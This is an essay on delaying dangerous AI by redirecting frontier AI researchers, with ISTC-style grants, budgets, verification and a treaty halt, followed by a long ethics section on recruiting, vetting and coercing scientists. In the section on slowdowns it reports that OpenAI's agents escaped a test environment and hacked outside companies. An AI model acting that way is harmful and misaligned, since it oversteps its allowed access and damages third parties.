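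*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement over how far this will go to flawed data and models. Trammell likewise proposes giving growing numbers of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how fast they solve it. Until someone has good results, a government can't know whether a researcher it recruits today will matter for one year or ten. Neufeld's office needs a law, a budget, a list of names and a vetting process before it can hire anyone. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, its first recruits would arrive as their skills were losing most of their value.

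## Could AI researchers be paid to move to safety or civilian work?

Hiring a rival's AI researchers into a competing lab would probably bring dangerous AI sooner. Paying researchers at all the leading labs to do something else would delay it, because they would leave the race instead of joining a competitor. The obvious model is the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), the Moscow body that gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research.

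A center for AI researchers would need a way to identify whom to approach, an attractive offer, harmless work for them to do, a way to check that they did it, and a rule for when to stop paying them. The ISTC never found a reliable way to identify weapons scientists, but it had little trouble making an attractive offer. With AI researchers, identifying them is easier than making an attractive offer.

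### Who would be eligible

AI companies publish the names of many of the people who work on their models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,708 contributors credited on six models: 470 on OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 on Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 on Meta's Llama 3 and a total of 544 on models from three Chinese companies. Because Anthropic and some others don't name their contributors, Scher and colleagues estimated the technical staff of the top companies at about 5,000.

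They think only a few hundred of the 5,000 are critical. David Luan, who led an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a giant computing budget. A program for 500 people could therefore cover most of the critical researchers, if it chose the right people.

The list would need constant updating. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in a year. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there less than ten months, largely because the company had been hiring fast.

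### What would they accept?

In the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher at a Russian institute earned about $100 a month, according to a report by the US National Academies. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) reports average pay of about $30 a month at Vladimir Nechai's weapons center. The ISTC paid researchers directly and allowed institutes to take only 10% for overhead, so a modest grant could multiply a scientist's income.

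Anthropic's employee costs averaged $106,920 per person per month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That average covers all staff, not just researchers, and is about a thousand times the Russian researcher's pay, not adjusted for inflation. OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

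The most sought-after people get far larger offers, though the reported figures are hard to verify. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million, which its spokesman denied. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, says Meta offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch a package that could have reached $1.5 billion if its shares did very well. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, and announced his departure in September 2026. In China, headhunters cite pay of 8 to 9 million yuan a year (over $1.1 million) for the best new PhDs, but no company has confirmed this.

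Many of these people no longer need a salary. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of their shares by June 2026, and Anthropic's stock market listing that November made many more of them rich. Someone with $20 million is hard to tempt with a grant. But wealthy researchers can also afford to leave on principle, and that September an Anthropic researcher resigned out of fear that the labs were racing to build something nobody could control.

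That suggests the offer should appeal to conscience as well as pay. But the researchers most willing to leave would be those most worried about the danger. If they left, the people still building frontier AI would on average be less worried, and the labs would lose some of the staff most likely to object to a reckless decision. The ISTC did not face this problem, because hardly anyone was counting on worried scientists inside Soviet weapons institutes to restrain the work.

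### What would 500 people cost?

The table below gives a rough budget for moving 500 researchers for three years. It assumes that each researcher gets a set of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 in 2025. It also assumes that overhead adds 10%, the ISTC's limit. The middle pay figure is Anthropic's average, and the lowest and highest are assumptions.

| Pay per person per year | Pay for three years | Total with chips and overhead |
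|---|---|---|
| $400,000, a good salary without stock | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $1.28 million, Anthropic's average for all staff | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $5 million, for people the labs would fight to keep | $7.5 billion | $8.5 billion |

The middle total comes to about $4.8 million a person, more than 400 times what the ISTC spent on each participant. The total is twice the $1.2 billion that, according to Weiner, the United States spent between 1991 and 2008 on all its programs to keep Soviet weapons expertise from spreading. But Anthropic spends the same amount on its staff in a little over four months, and the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and chips in 2026.

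The labs would also make counteroffers, which could raise even the figure in the highest row. 宁明亮 argues that employers set these salaries based on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. A lab might therefore offer a little less to keep someone leaving for a safety institute than someone leaving for Google, but it would lose their work in either case.

Suppose that dangerous AI is two years away, that the 500 leave all the leading labs in proportion to their size, and that nobody replaces them. With λ = 0.5, as before, losing 500 average members of a workforce of 5,000 would delay dangerous AI by five or six weeks. If each of the 500 contributes five times as much as each person who stays, the labs lose 36% of their effective research labor and the delay is about six months. But if AI already does about two-thirds of the research, as one reading of METR's estimate implies,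 the delay in that second case falls to about seven weeks.

A government might still think seven weeks worth $2.4 billion. A foundation could pay instead, as George Soros's did for Soviet scientists. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that newly rich employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for causes to fund. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Forbes estimated at more than $3.7 billion each in early 2026. About an eighth of the pledged money would cover the middle budget. It would have to go through a body the founders did not control. Otherwise, Anthropic's owners would in effect be paying OpenAI's best researchers to stop competing with them.

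### Finding harmless work

Safety research is the natural choice for AI researchers, since they know how frontier models work, but it can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them on safety teams, published a method in which people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task. A second model learns to predict which attempt people will prefer, and the AI then trains to score well on those predictions. The researchers wanted a way to give AI goals that nobody could write down exactly. The same approach later turned models that only continued a text into chatbots that follow instructions, which helped start the commercial race.

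Defenders of that work can fairly say that someone else would soon have found the method, and that it also made models less likely to produce harmful answers. Some leakage is also tolerable. If a fifth of what the 500 did still helped the labs build more capable AI, the six-month delay would still be a little over four months.

The average can be misleading here, however, because progress sometimes comes from a single idea. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. One accidental discovery of that size would cancel the six months several times over. The center would have to review research plans in advance and results before publication. Even then, what a piece of research will lead to is inherently difficult to predict, as Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier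 AI Research*.

Some safety topics carry less of this risk, such as protecting models from theft, testing them for dangerous abilities, and checking what a data center's chips are doing. Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, and several of the most useful need a lot of engineering before they can be used. Former lab staff would be well suited to that work, which would not make models smarter but might teach evaders what inspectors look for.

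Civilian work would be safer still, because a researcher who moves to drug discovery takes as much labor out of the race as one who moves to safety, and is less likely to speed it up by accident. The MIRI draft would permit and encourage AI research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials, climate modeling, and robots for particular tasks. The center would have to review these projects too, since a model that designs drugs might help someone design a poison. Safety research would also miss out on people it badly needs.

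Existing programs do parts of this on a small scale. MATS, a training program that began in Berkeley, pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors for a few months, and Anthropic pays fellows to do safety research under its staff's supervision. These programs mostly recruit from outside the frontier labs, so they add safety researchers but draw few people away from building more capable models. Their graduates can also join teams that build such models and use their new skills there.

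Chinese and Western scientists have cooperated on AI safety mainly through discussion. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from both sides, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Venice in 2024 they called for international funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification, the closest thing so far to a shared proposal for an ISTC for AI. Such funds would pay for projects, though, and would not necessarily require anyone to leave a frontier lab.

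### Checking that they do it

A Russian scientist with a part-time civilian job could spend the rest of the week on weapons, and an AI researcher paid to move to other work could similarly keep developing AI from home. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

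Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a researcher who wants to know whether an idea matters at the frontier needs a large cluster, which is much harder to hide from inspectors. The center could therefore worry less about what its grantees do on their own computers and more about whether they are in touch with anyone who has thousands of chips.

Several checks on Scher's list would suit this purpose, such as interviews, monitoring software on work computers, resident auditors, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Governments would face legal challenges if they imposed such monitoring on every AI researcher, but a grant program could make consent a condition of the money, as employers do with staff who handle secrets.

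Getting governments to accept the checks would be harder. When Russia's parliament debated the ISTC, opponents said that diplomatic immunity would let the center's staff spy and that its auditing rules would open secret sites to foreigners. Beijing could make the same objections, and it already requires some AI researchers to ask permission before they travel. A researcher who took American money to leave a Chinese lab would look like a defector, so China would have to help found any AI center, as Russia helped found the ISTC. The ISTC let each government choose which projects its own money went to. The same rule would help here, because Congress is unlikely to put American funds into a pool that China helps to spend.

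### When a slowdown leaves researchers idle

Redirection is expensive now mainly because the labs are racing. 宁明亮 expects the extra pay to disappear when the race ends or when researchers stop being the scarcest input. If governments agreed to halt frontier development, the labs would have little reason to outbid anyone for people whose work was illegal, and the lowest row of the budget would be the realistic one.

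Some employees of AI labs have asked for a way to slow down. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading American labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) soon put the number of signers at 1,324. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

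The letter asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). OpenAI backed the letter, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The signers wanted to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not call for an immediate halt.

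The letter has the same weakness as the survey of Russian scientists as a guide to who would accept redirection, because signing it did not require anyone to stop working. The signers were also asking for something that would slow every lab together, which is easier to accept than giving up a job while colleagues carry on. Still, the 1,324 signers have said publicly that a slowdown may be needed, so they are an obvious group for a redirection program to ask first.

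The MIRI draft shows what a halt might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Article VIII would restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites that inspectors could miss, and on faster AI chips. Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punish violations. International inspectors could interview former researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in certain organizations.

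In their commentary on Article IX, Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs. They add that it shows how incentives could work alongside penalties for experts who "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". They also cite Project Paperclip as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But neither article sets aside money for people who lose their jobs.

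Filling that gap by paying all 5,000 technical staff $400,000 a year would cost $2 billion annually, less than a third of what Anthropic alone now spends on its employees. Most of the staff would not need the money, because companies could keep running their existing models and engineers this skilled would easily find other jobs. That is another difference from Russia, where Weiner found that American programs supported thousands of scientists through the worst years but created few lasting jobs.

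The money would be for the few who might otherwise join a secret project or move to a country outside the agreement. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If the number of researchers fell in the same proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would remain. A grant would probably not sway someone determined to build superintelligence, but it might sway someone who would join a secret project only for the pay or the interesting work.

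The center would have to exist before the halt began. The United States, Germany and Russia proposed the ISTC in February 1992, and its four founders signed the agreement that November. Because Russia had still not ratified it, the founders put the agreement into effect by a temporary protocol, and the ISTC opened in March 1994. In the meantime, Russian officers had to stop missile specialists at a Moscow airport. If a halt on AI came as suddenly as the Soviet collapse, a two-year wait could give a secret project time to hire the people it needed.

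Governments would also need to decide when to stop paying. The American programs in Russia went on long after salaries had recovered, partly because the Energy Department had no test for ending them. An AI center could pay grants for as long as the halt lasted, which MIRI thinks might be decades. Supporting 500 people at $400,000 a year for 20 years would cost $4 billion. Their skills would go out of date slowly, since the frontier would not be moving much.

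The grants would also lose their purpose if AI could do the research without people. Scher notes that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but that a project with sufficiently capable AI would need only compute. If the halt came after that point, a secret project would not need the idle researchers, and governments would do better to spend the money on finding hidden chips.

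## Is it right to use scientists in this way?

Recruiting a scientist can slow a rival and still wrong someone. For example, the recruiter may shield a scientist who tortured prisoners, or the police may visit a defector's parents. A careful recruiter can avoid some of these wrongs, but others are inherent in the method.

### Employing wrongdoers

Unit 731 was the best-known part of the Japanese army's biological weapons program in occupied China. Its doctors, led by General Ishii Shiro, infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and cholera and dissected some of them alive. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) gives a documented total of 850 deaths up to 1943. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) reports an estimate of 3,000 people dissected. Ishii's men demolished their headquarters at the end of the war, so nobody is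 likely to settle the number.

In July 1947 Brigadier General Charles Willoughby, the head of intelligence for the American occupation, told his superiors how his officers had persuaded the unit's scientists to talk. They had spent no more than 200,000 yen on cash payments, food, gifts and hotel bills, which Willoughby called "a mere pittance" for twenty years of research. The scientists also escaped prosecution. The Tokyo tribunal that tried Japan's wartime leaders heard nothing about biological warfare, and one of its judges, B.V.A. Röling, learned only in 1981 that the American government had kept the evidence from the court. When the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese for biological warfare crimes in 1949, General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, dismissed the trial as "false communist propaganda".

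A defender of the deal can argue that the data might have protected Americans from a Soviet germ attack, that nobody could ethically repeat the experiments, and that a public trial would have shared the results with Moscow. Willoughby thought the reports on human subjects were the only information of their kind in the world. But the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII* quotes the historian Sheldon Harris's judgment that the data were at best "of minor significance". The Soviet Union held its own prisoners from the program and had given American prosecutors evidence in 1946, so the deal could not have kept the whole program secret from Moscow. Willoughby also stressed the data's value for America's own biological weapons.

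Even valuable data would not have justified this bargain. Prosecutors often spare a minor offender in order to convict the person in charge, but here the person in charge, Ishii, went free and died at home in 1959. *Researching Japanese War Crimes Records* (Drea, Bradsher and colleagues, 2006) reports that Allied courts convicted about 4,300 people of conventional war crimes and sentenced almost 1,000 to death. The United States also gave up a claim that was not its own, since most of Ishii's victims were Chinese.

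Secrecy kept the victims from seeking justice for decades. *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes how former members became university presidents and heads of medical associations, while most of Japanese society kept silent for about thirty years. In 1997, 180 Chinese victims and relatives sued in Tokyo. The court accepted that Japanese planes had dropped the plague-carrying fleas that infected them, but it refused compensation on legal grounds. Devolder argues in *U.S. Complicity and Japan's Wartime Medical Atrocities* that the United States is heavily complicit and still owes a response. The historian Jeanne Guillemin, whose book Mirsky reviewed in *Hidden Atrocities*, thinks both governments should at least apologize to China.

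Watkins describes the conflict after 1945 as one between officials who wanted to hang such people and officials who wanted to hire them. A state could do some of both, for example by having a court approve a lighter sentence in return for full and public testimony. But Paperclip's lenient screening showed that someone other than the recruiting agency has to judge the candidates. Few AI researchers would raise this problem, though a recruiter might want one who had built tools for tracking a persecuted minority.

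### Those left behind

In 2001 Ghana lost 500 nurses, more than twice as many as graduated there that year. The figure appears in a 2015 book in which two philosophers, Gillian Brock and Michael Blake, debate whether governments may restrict emigration. According to Kolers's review, *Debating Brain Drain*, Brock thinks a "responsible, but poor" government may sometimes delay skilled people who want to leave, or tax what they earn abroad. For example, it might require a year's work in a neglected district before granting a medical degree. Students who accept training on those terms owe something for it, and the taxpayers who funded it expected nurses in return.

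Blake replies that everyone has a duty to reduce global injustice, so it is unfair to force that duty only on people who happened to be born in poor countries. He thinks a state may not hold an innocent person who wants to leave, even for a day, except perhaps in an extreme emergency. Kolers is uneasy about Blake's advice to deal with a poor country's corruption first, because patients cannot wait for that. Carens, in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, thinks Blake and Brock agree on principle more than their debate suggests. He also wants to ask what rich states owe the countries whose skilled people they take in, which is the more useful question for a recruiter.

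Brock's argument depends on what the emigrants would have done at home. A country has a strong claim on its nurses because sick people need them, but nobody in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a comparable claim on a chemist's help with nerve gas. The argument also applies only to governments that try to meet their citizens' needs responsibly, which excludes North Korea, and only to poor countries, which makes it hard to apply to China. A government could answer that its weapons also protect its citizens. That is sometimes true, especially for a small state with a nuclear-armed enemy, so the objection to recruiting a country's scientists is stronger when their program is defensive.

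AI programs are harder to sort because the engineer who trains a frontier model may also be improving medical diagnosis, and recruiting that engineer deprives the public at home of both kinds of work. The recruiter's intention also matters. A British hospital that hires a Ghanaian nurse does not want Ghana's wards to be short of staff, whereas the purpose of denial is to make the rival worse off. That purpose is defensible if the rival loses a means of threatening others. If the recruiter merely wants the rival's economy to do worse, the people left behind have a fair complaint, even if the offer was generous.

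Russia in the 1990s was a mixed case because its physicists taught students as well as designing weapons, and the country was poor. The ISTC's grants avoided most of this objection because the scientists stayed in their own country.

### Freedom to leave

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right treaty law. It allows restrictions only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind China as it binds the United States and Russia. Article 12 is still the best available standard for judging exit controls.

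The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, has addressed scientists' situation almost directly. Its *General Comment No. 27* (1999) says that a state may not stop people from leaving the country merely because they hold "State secrets". A restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work, be proportionate to the interest it protects, and rest on precise criteria that do not give officials unlimited discretion. The committee also criticized governments that keep family members from travelling together or demand supporting statements from an applicant's employer.

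China's controls on AI researchers do badly by these standards. Officials work from a list that outsiders cannot see, and the law lets them withhold their reasons. The reported rule on relatives is the worst part. A researcher's young child cannot leak a training method abroad, so the rule makes sense only as a way of keeping the child in China to make sure the parent comes back.

Beijing does have a serious reply, which is that the usual milder measure, a confidentiality agreement, achieves little once an engineer is out of reach, as ASML's uncollected $845 million judgment shows. Writing about brain drain in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, Oberman (2016) accepts that a government may sometimes curb emigration in an emergency, but only if the curb is proportionate and there is convincing evidence that it is necessary and effective. The people it holds must also have a duty to help their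 compatriots, and to do so by staying. People who face persecution or separation from their families have no such duty. Oberman adds that a government cannot plead necessity if its own failings created the need, as with the Berlin Wall, which may have been necessary to keep East Germany functioning under a regime that was itself unnecessary.

By that standard, Russian officers were probably right to stop the missile specialists at a Moscow airport in 1992. The officers had evidence that a particular group was going to do particular harm in North Korea, and the specialists had no duty to Pyongyang that would outweigh the harm. A rule that covers several thousand engineers because of where they work cannot meet that standard.

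Democracies are also tempted by such restrictions. Rehman favors an executive order banning American citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. This would restrict people less than an exit ban, since they could still travel, but it would limit their choice of occupation, which Oberman counts among the freedoms that make the right to leave worth having.

Visa bans are legally different, because no treaty gives people a general right to enter a foreign country. The committee notes that emigrants can choose a destination only if that state agrees. Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students from the United States, therefore doesn't violate Article 12. The moral distinction is weaker. Oberman argues that immigration matters for the same reasons as emigration, such as the chance to work, study or marry abroad, and he thinks unjustified immigration restrictions are the more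 pressing danger. A government that condemns Beijing for preventing a student from leaving, but refuses that student a visa, does little to defend the student's freedom.

### The recruits and their relatives

An adult who understands the risks of defecting can accept them. Relatives who may be punished for the defection usually get no such choice, and the recruiter often can't ask them without giving the plan away. The government that punishes the relatives bears most of the blame, but a recruiter who can foresee the punishment and makes the offer anyway shares some of it.

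A recruiter therefore owes it to leading recruits to admit their families, as Rehman proposes, and doing so also helps prevent blackmail. A recruiter also owes candidates an honest account of what has happened to others, including Shahram Amiri's execution. Recruits' right to live in the new country should not depend on staying useful. If it does, those whose skills go out of date, as AI researchers' skills may soon, will have to choose between homelessness and returning to a government that may regard them as traitors.

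People who refuse an offer can suffer too. An unexpected email from an American government office could lead to a researcher in Beijing being interrogated or denied a promotion. A program that anyone can apply to avoids this risk, but it is more exposed to spies than one that chooses whom to approach. Recruiters can reduce this tradeoff by approaching only people who are already abroad. That would exclude most of the staff of Chinese labs, but exit controls already put them largely out of reach.

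Recruits may also need protection from violence. Rehman warns that a desperate rival might abduct or harm leading AI scientists in the United States. He adds that China is developing a platform called Supermind to track millions of technology specialists worldwide. A well-publicized recruit would be easy to find.

### Courting and suspecting the same people

A government that recruits Chinese scientists will also want to vet them. Rehman wants more of them to come, but he wants a "draconian" process of naturalization and security clearance for those who stay. He says officials should not use this process as an excuse for racial profiling. The China Initiative cases showed how hard it is to combine strict vetting with that safeguard.

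Investigators have some reason to look more closely at recruits with relatives in China, because those recruits are easier to pressure. A Chinese surname alone is not a reason, yet the China Initiative frightened many people whose only link to China was their surname. Checks based on a person's access to sensitive work would also catch people whom checks based on ancestry miss, such as Charles Lieber.

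According to Jones's review of her book, *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre thinks the usual privacy objection to mass surveillance is weaker than people suppose, since computers do most of the monitoring. She thinks a better objection is that biased systems put the burden on groups that are already badly off, though she concedes that this objection would disappear if officials could remove the bias. Until they do, a fair system would at least compensate wrongly accused people such as Gang Chen.

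A recruiter has an additional obligation because it invited these people. It should finish its checks before a recruit sells a home and moves a family, and tell the recruit what would justify reopening them. Otherwise, one office will promise a welcome that another can withdraw because of the same connections that made the person worth recruiting.

### Offers, deception, threats and killing

An open offer to a rival's scientist doesn't treat the scientist merely as a means, because the scientist can decline and carry on as before. The recruiter's strategic motive doesn't change that, just as an employer may hire someone partly to hurt a competitor. Officials who speak of denying a rival its "top minds" do talk about people as if they were equipment, and critics may find that language ugly.

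Covert inducement takes away some of that choice, because the agent may lie about who is paying or exploit a debt or an affair. Immanuel Kant called spying an "infernal art". Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, disagrees, but she allows deception, manipulation and the encouragement of treason only when they are a necessary, proportionate and effective way to prevent violations of fundamental rights, and never for economic advantage alone. She thinks an agency may threaten to expose an official's secret to make that official do what duty already requires, although it may be wrong to carry out the threat. She does not allow agents to seduce people under a false identity in order to blackmail them, which she regards as rape.

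Fabre also holds that nobody owes loyalty to a community's unjust projects, and that citizens cannot commit treason against a state that persecutes them. Jones goes further, suggesting that people may have a special reason to stop wrongs by their own community. This reasoning is persuasive for a scientist who knows that the weapon is meant for aggression. But most scientists in a secret program know only their own part of it, and the foreign agent who explains the rest has a strong motive to exaggerate. Dudai, in *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer*, accepts Fabre's basic case but asks how recruiting informers affects the societies they come from. In a laboratory, colleagues would probably stop trusting one another. That would suit a saboteur, but it would also harm people who had done nothing wrong.

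Her conditions would rule out most covert recruitment of AI researchers. A Chinese engineer who makes a cheaper chatbot is not violating anyone's fundamental rights. If building very dangerous AI counts as an unjust threat, the leading American labs pose that threat first. A government that used this argument against DeepSeek's staff would have to explain why it did not also apply to OpenAI's.

Coercion and killing leave scientists no choice. Meisels (2014) notes in *Assassination* that scientists are legally civilians, protected by the laws against murder even in wartime. But modern just war theory partly extends combatant status to civilians responsible for unjust threats, so some weapons scientists may be morally liable to attack. Rehman quotes this kind of argument and concludes that American officials might have to reconsider such methods if an adversary were clearly about to win the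 race to powerful AI.

That conclusion is hard to accept even if Meisels is right about bomb designers. To be justified, a killing has to be effective as well as aimed at a liable person, and Tobey (2012) judged that the attacks on Iranian scientists could delay a program modestly but not halt it. Killing also can't be undone if the intelligence is wrong. If Moe Berg had shot Heisenberg, it would have been for nothing. Any rule that made AI researchers in Shanghai legitimate targets would also apply to those in San Francisco.

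Open offers differ in kind from threats and killing because they leave the decision to the scientist. In practice, though, an offer can be hard to tell from a threat. An Iranian physicist who got a generous foreign offer in 2011, when unknown attackers were killing his colleagues, could reasonably have taken it as a threat. Offers, threats and killings also all begin with a list of names. A government could use a database of the world's most important AI researchers to send job offers, but anyone who stole it could use it to decide whom to detain or attack.

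### Paying people to stop

Paying scientists to stop dangerous work can look like paying a blackmailer. In 1995, a Russian bomb designer got a Western grant because the designer could sell weapons expertise, while a schoolteacher whose pay was just as late got nothing. Fabre's view strengthens this objection, because she holds that the more responsible people are for an unjust threat, the more they should be willing to sacrifice to avert it. On that view, AI researchers who believe their work endangers everyone ought to leave it without being given $1.28 million a year to make up for their lost pay.

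The best reply is that a duty nobody enforces doesn't stop anyone, and if a grant keeps a weapons designer out of Pyongyang, the schoolteacher is safer too. The ISTC's grants also differed from the payments to Unit 731's scientists, who were rewarded for what they had already done and weren't asked to change how they lived. The ISTC paid for new work, and most of its grantees had done nothing worse than serve their own country's weapons program.

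A sponsor can limit the unfairness by paying only people who joined a dangerous project before a cutoff date, so that nobody gains by joining one to be paid to leave. The US Energy Department did something like this when it asked for weapons experience from before 1991. The sponsor could also pay former lab staff no more than it pays safety researchers who never worked on frontier models. Few of the best-paid people would then accept, so a government would have to choose between fair pay and a longer delay to the technology. If it chose the longer delay, it could at least ask the AI companies to cover the higher pay.

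### The recruitment that would be hardest to fault

The most defensible offer would be public and go to a scientist who is already free to travel. It would draw the scientist out of work that threatens other people, without taking a country's doctors or its only physics teachers. An independent body would have investigated the scientist's past beforehand. The offer would include the family, guarantee permanent residence whether or not the recruit's skills stayed useful, and leave the recruit free to go home. The new job would be harmless and outside the recruiter's own version of the dangerous program.

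A visa for a Chinese doctoral graduate who wants to work on AI safety in Canada would meet most of these conditions. So would West Germany's effort to find its rocket engineers jobs at home, though those engineers had not been building missiles in secret for a dictator in their own country. Operation Paperclip and the Unit 731 deal fail several of the conditions.

The rival government would still object, and its objection would be reasonable if its program were defensive or the recruiting country's program were no safer. Blake would have little to object to, but someone who shares Brock's concern could still ask what the recruiter will do for the students who have lost their teacher. An Indian engineer who has waited ten years for an American green card might ask why a Chinese researcher gets one on arrival for having worked on something dangerous. The recruiter can answer that this makes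 the world safer, which may be true, but it does not shorten the engineer's wait.
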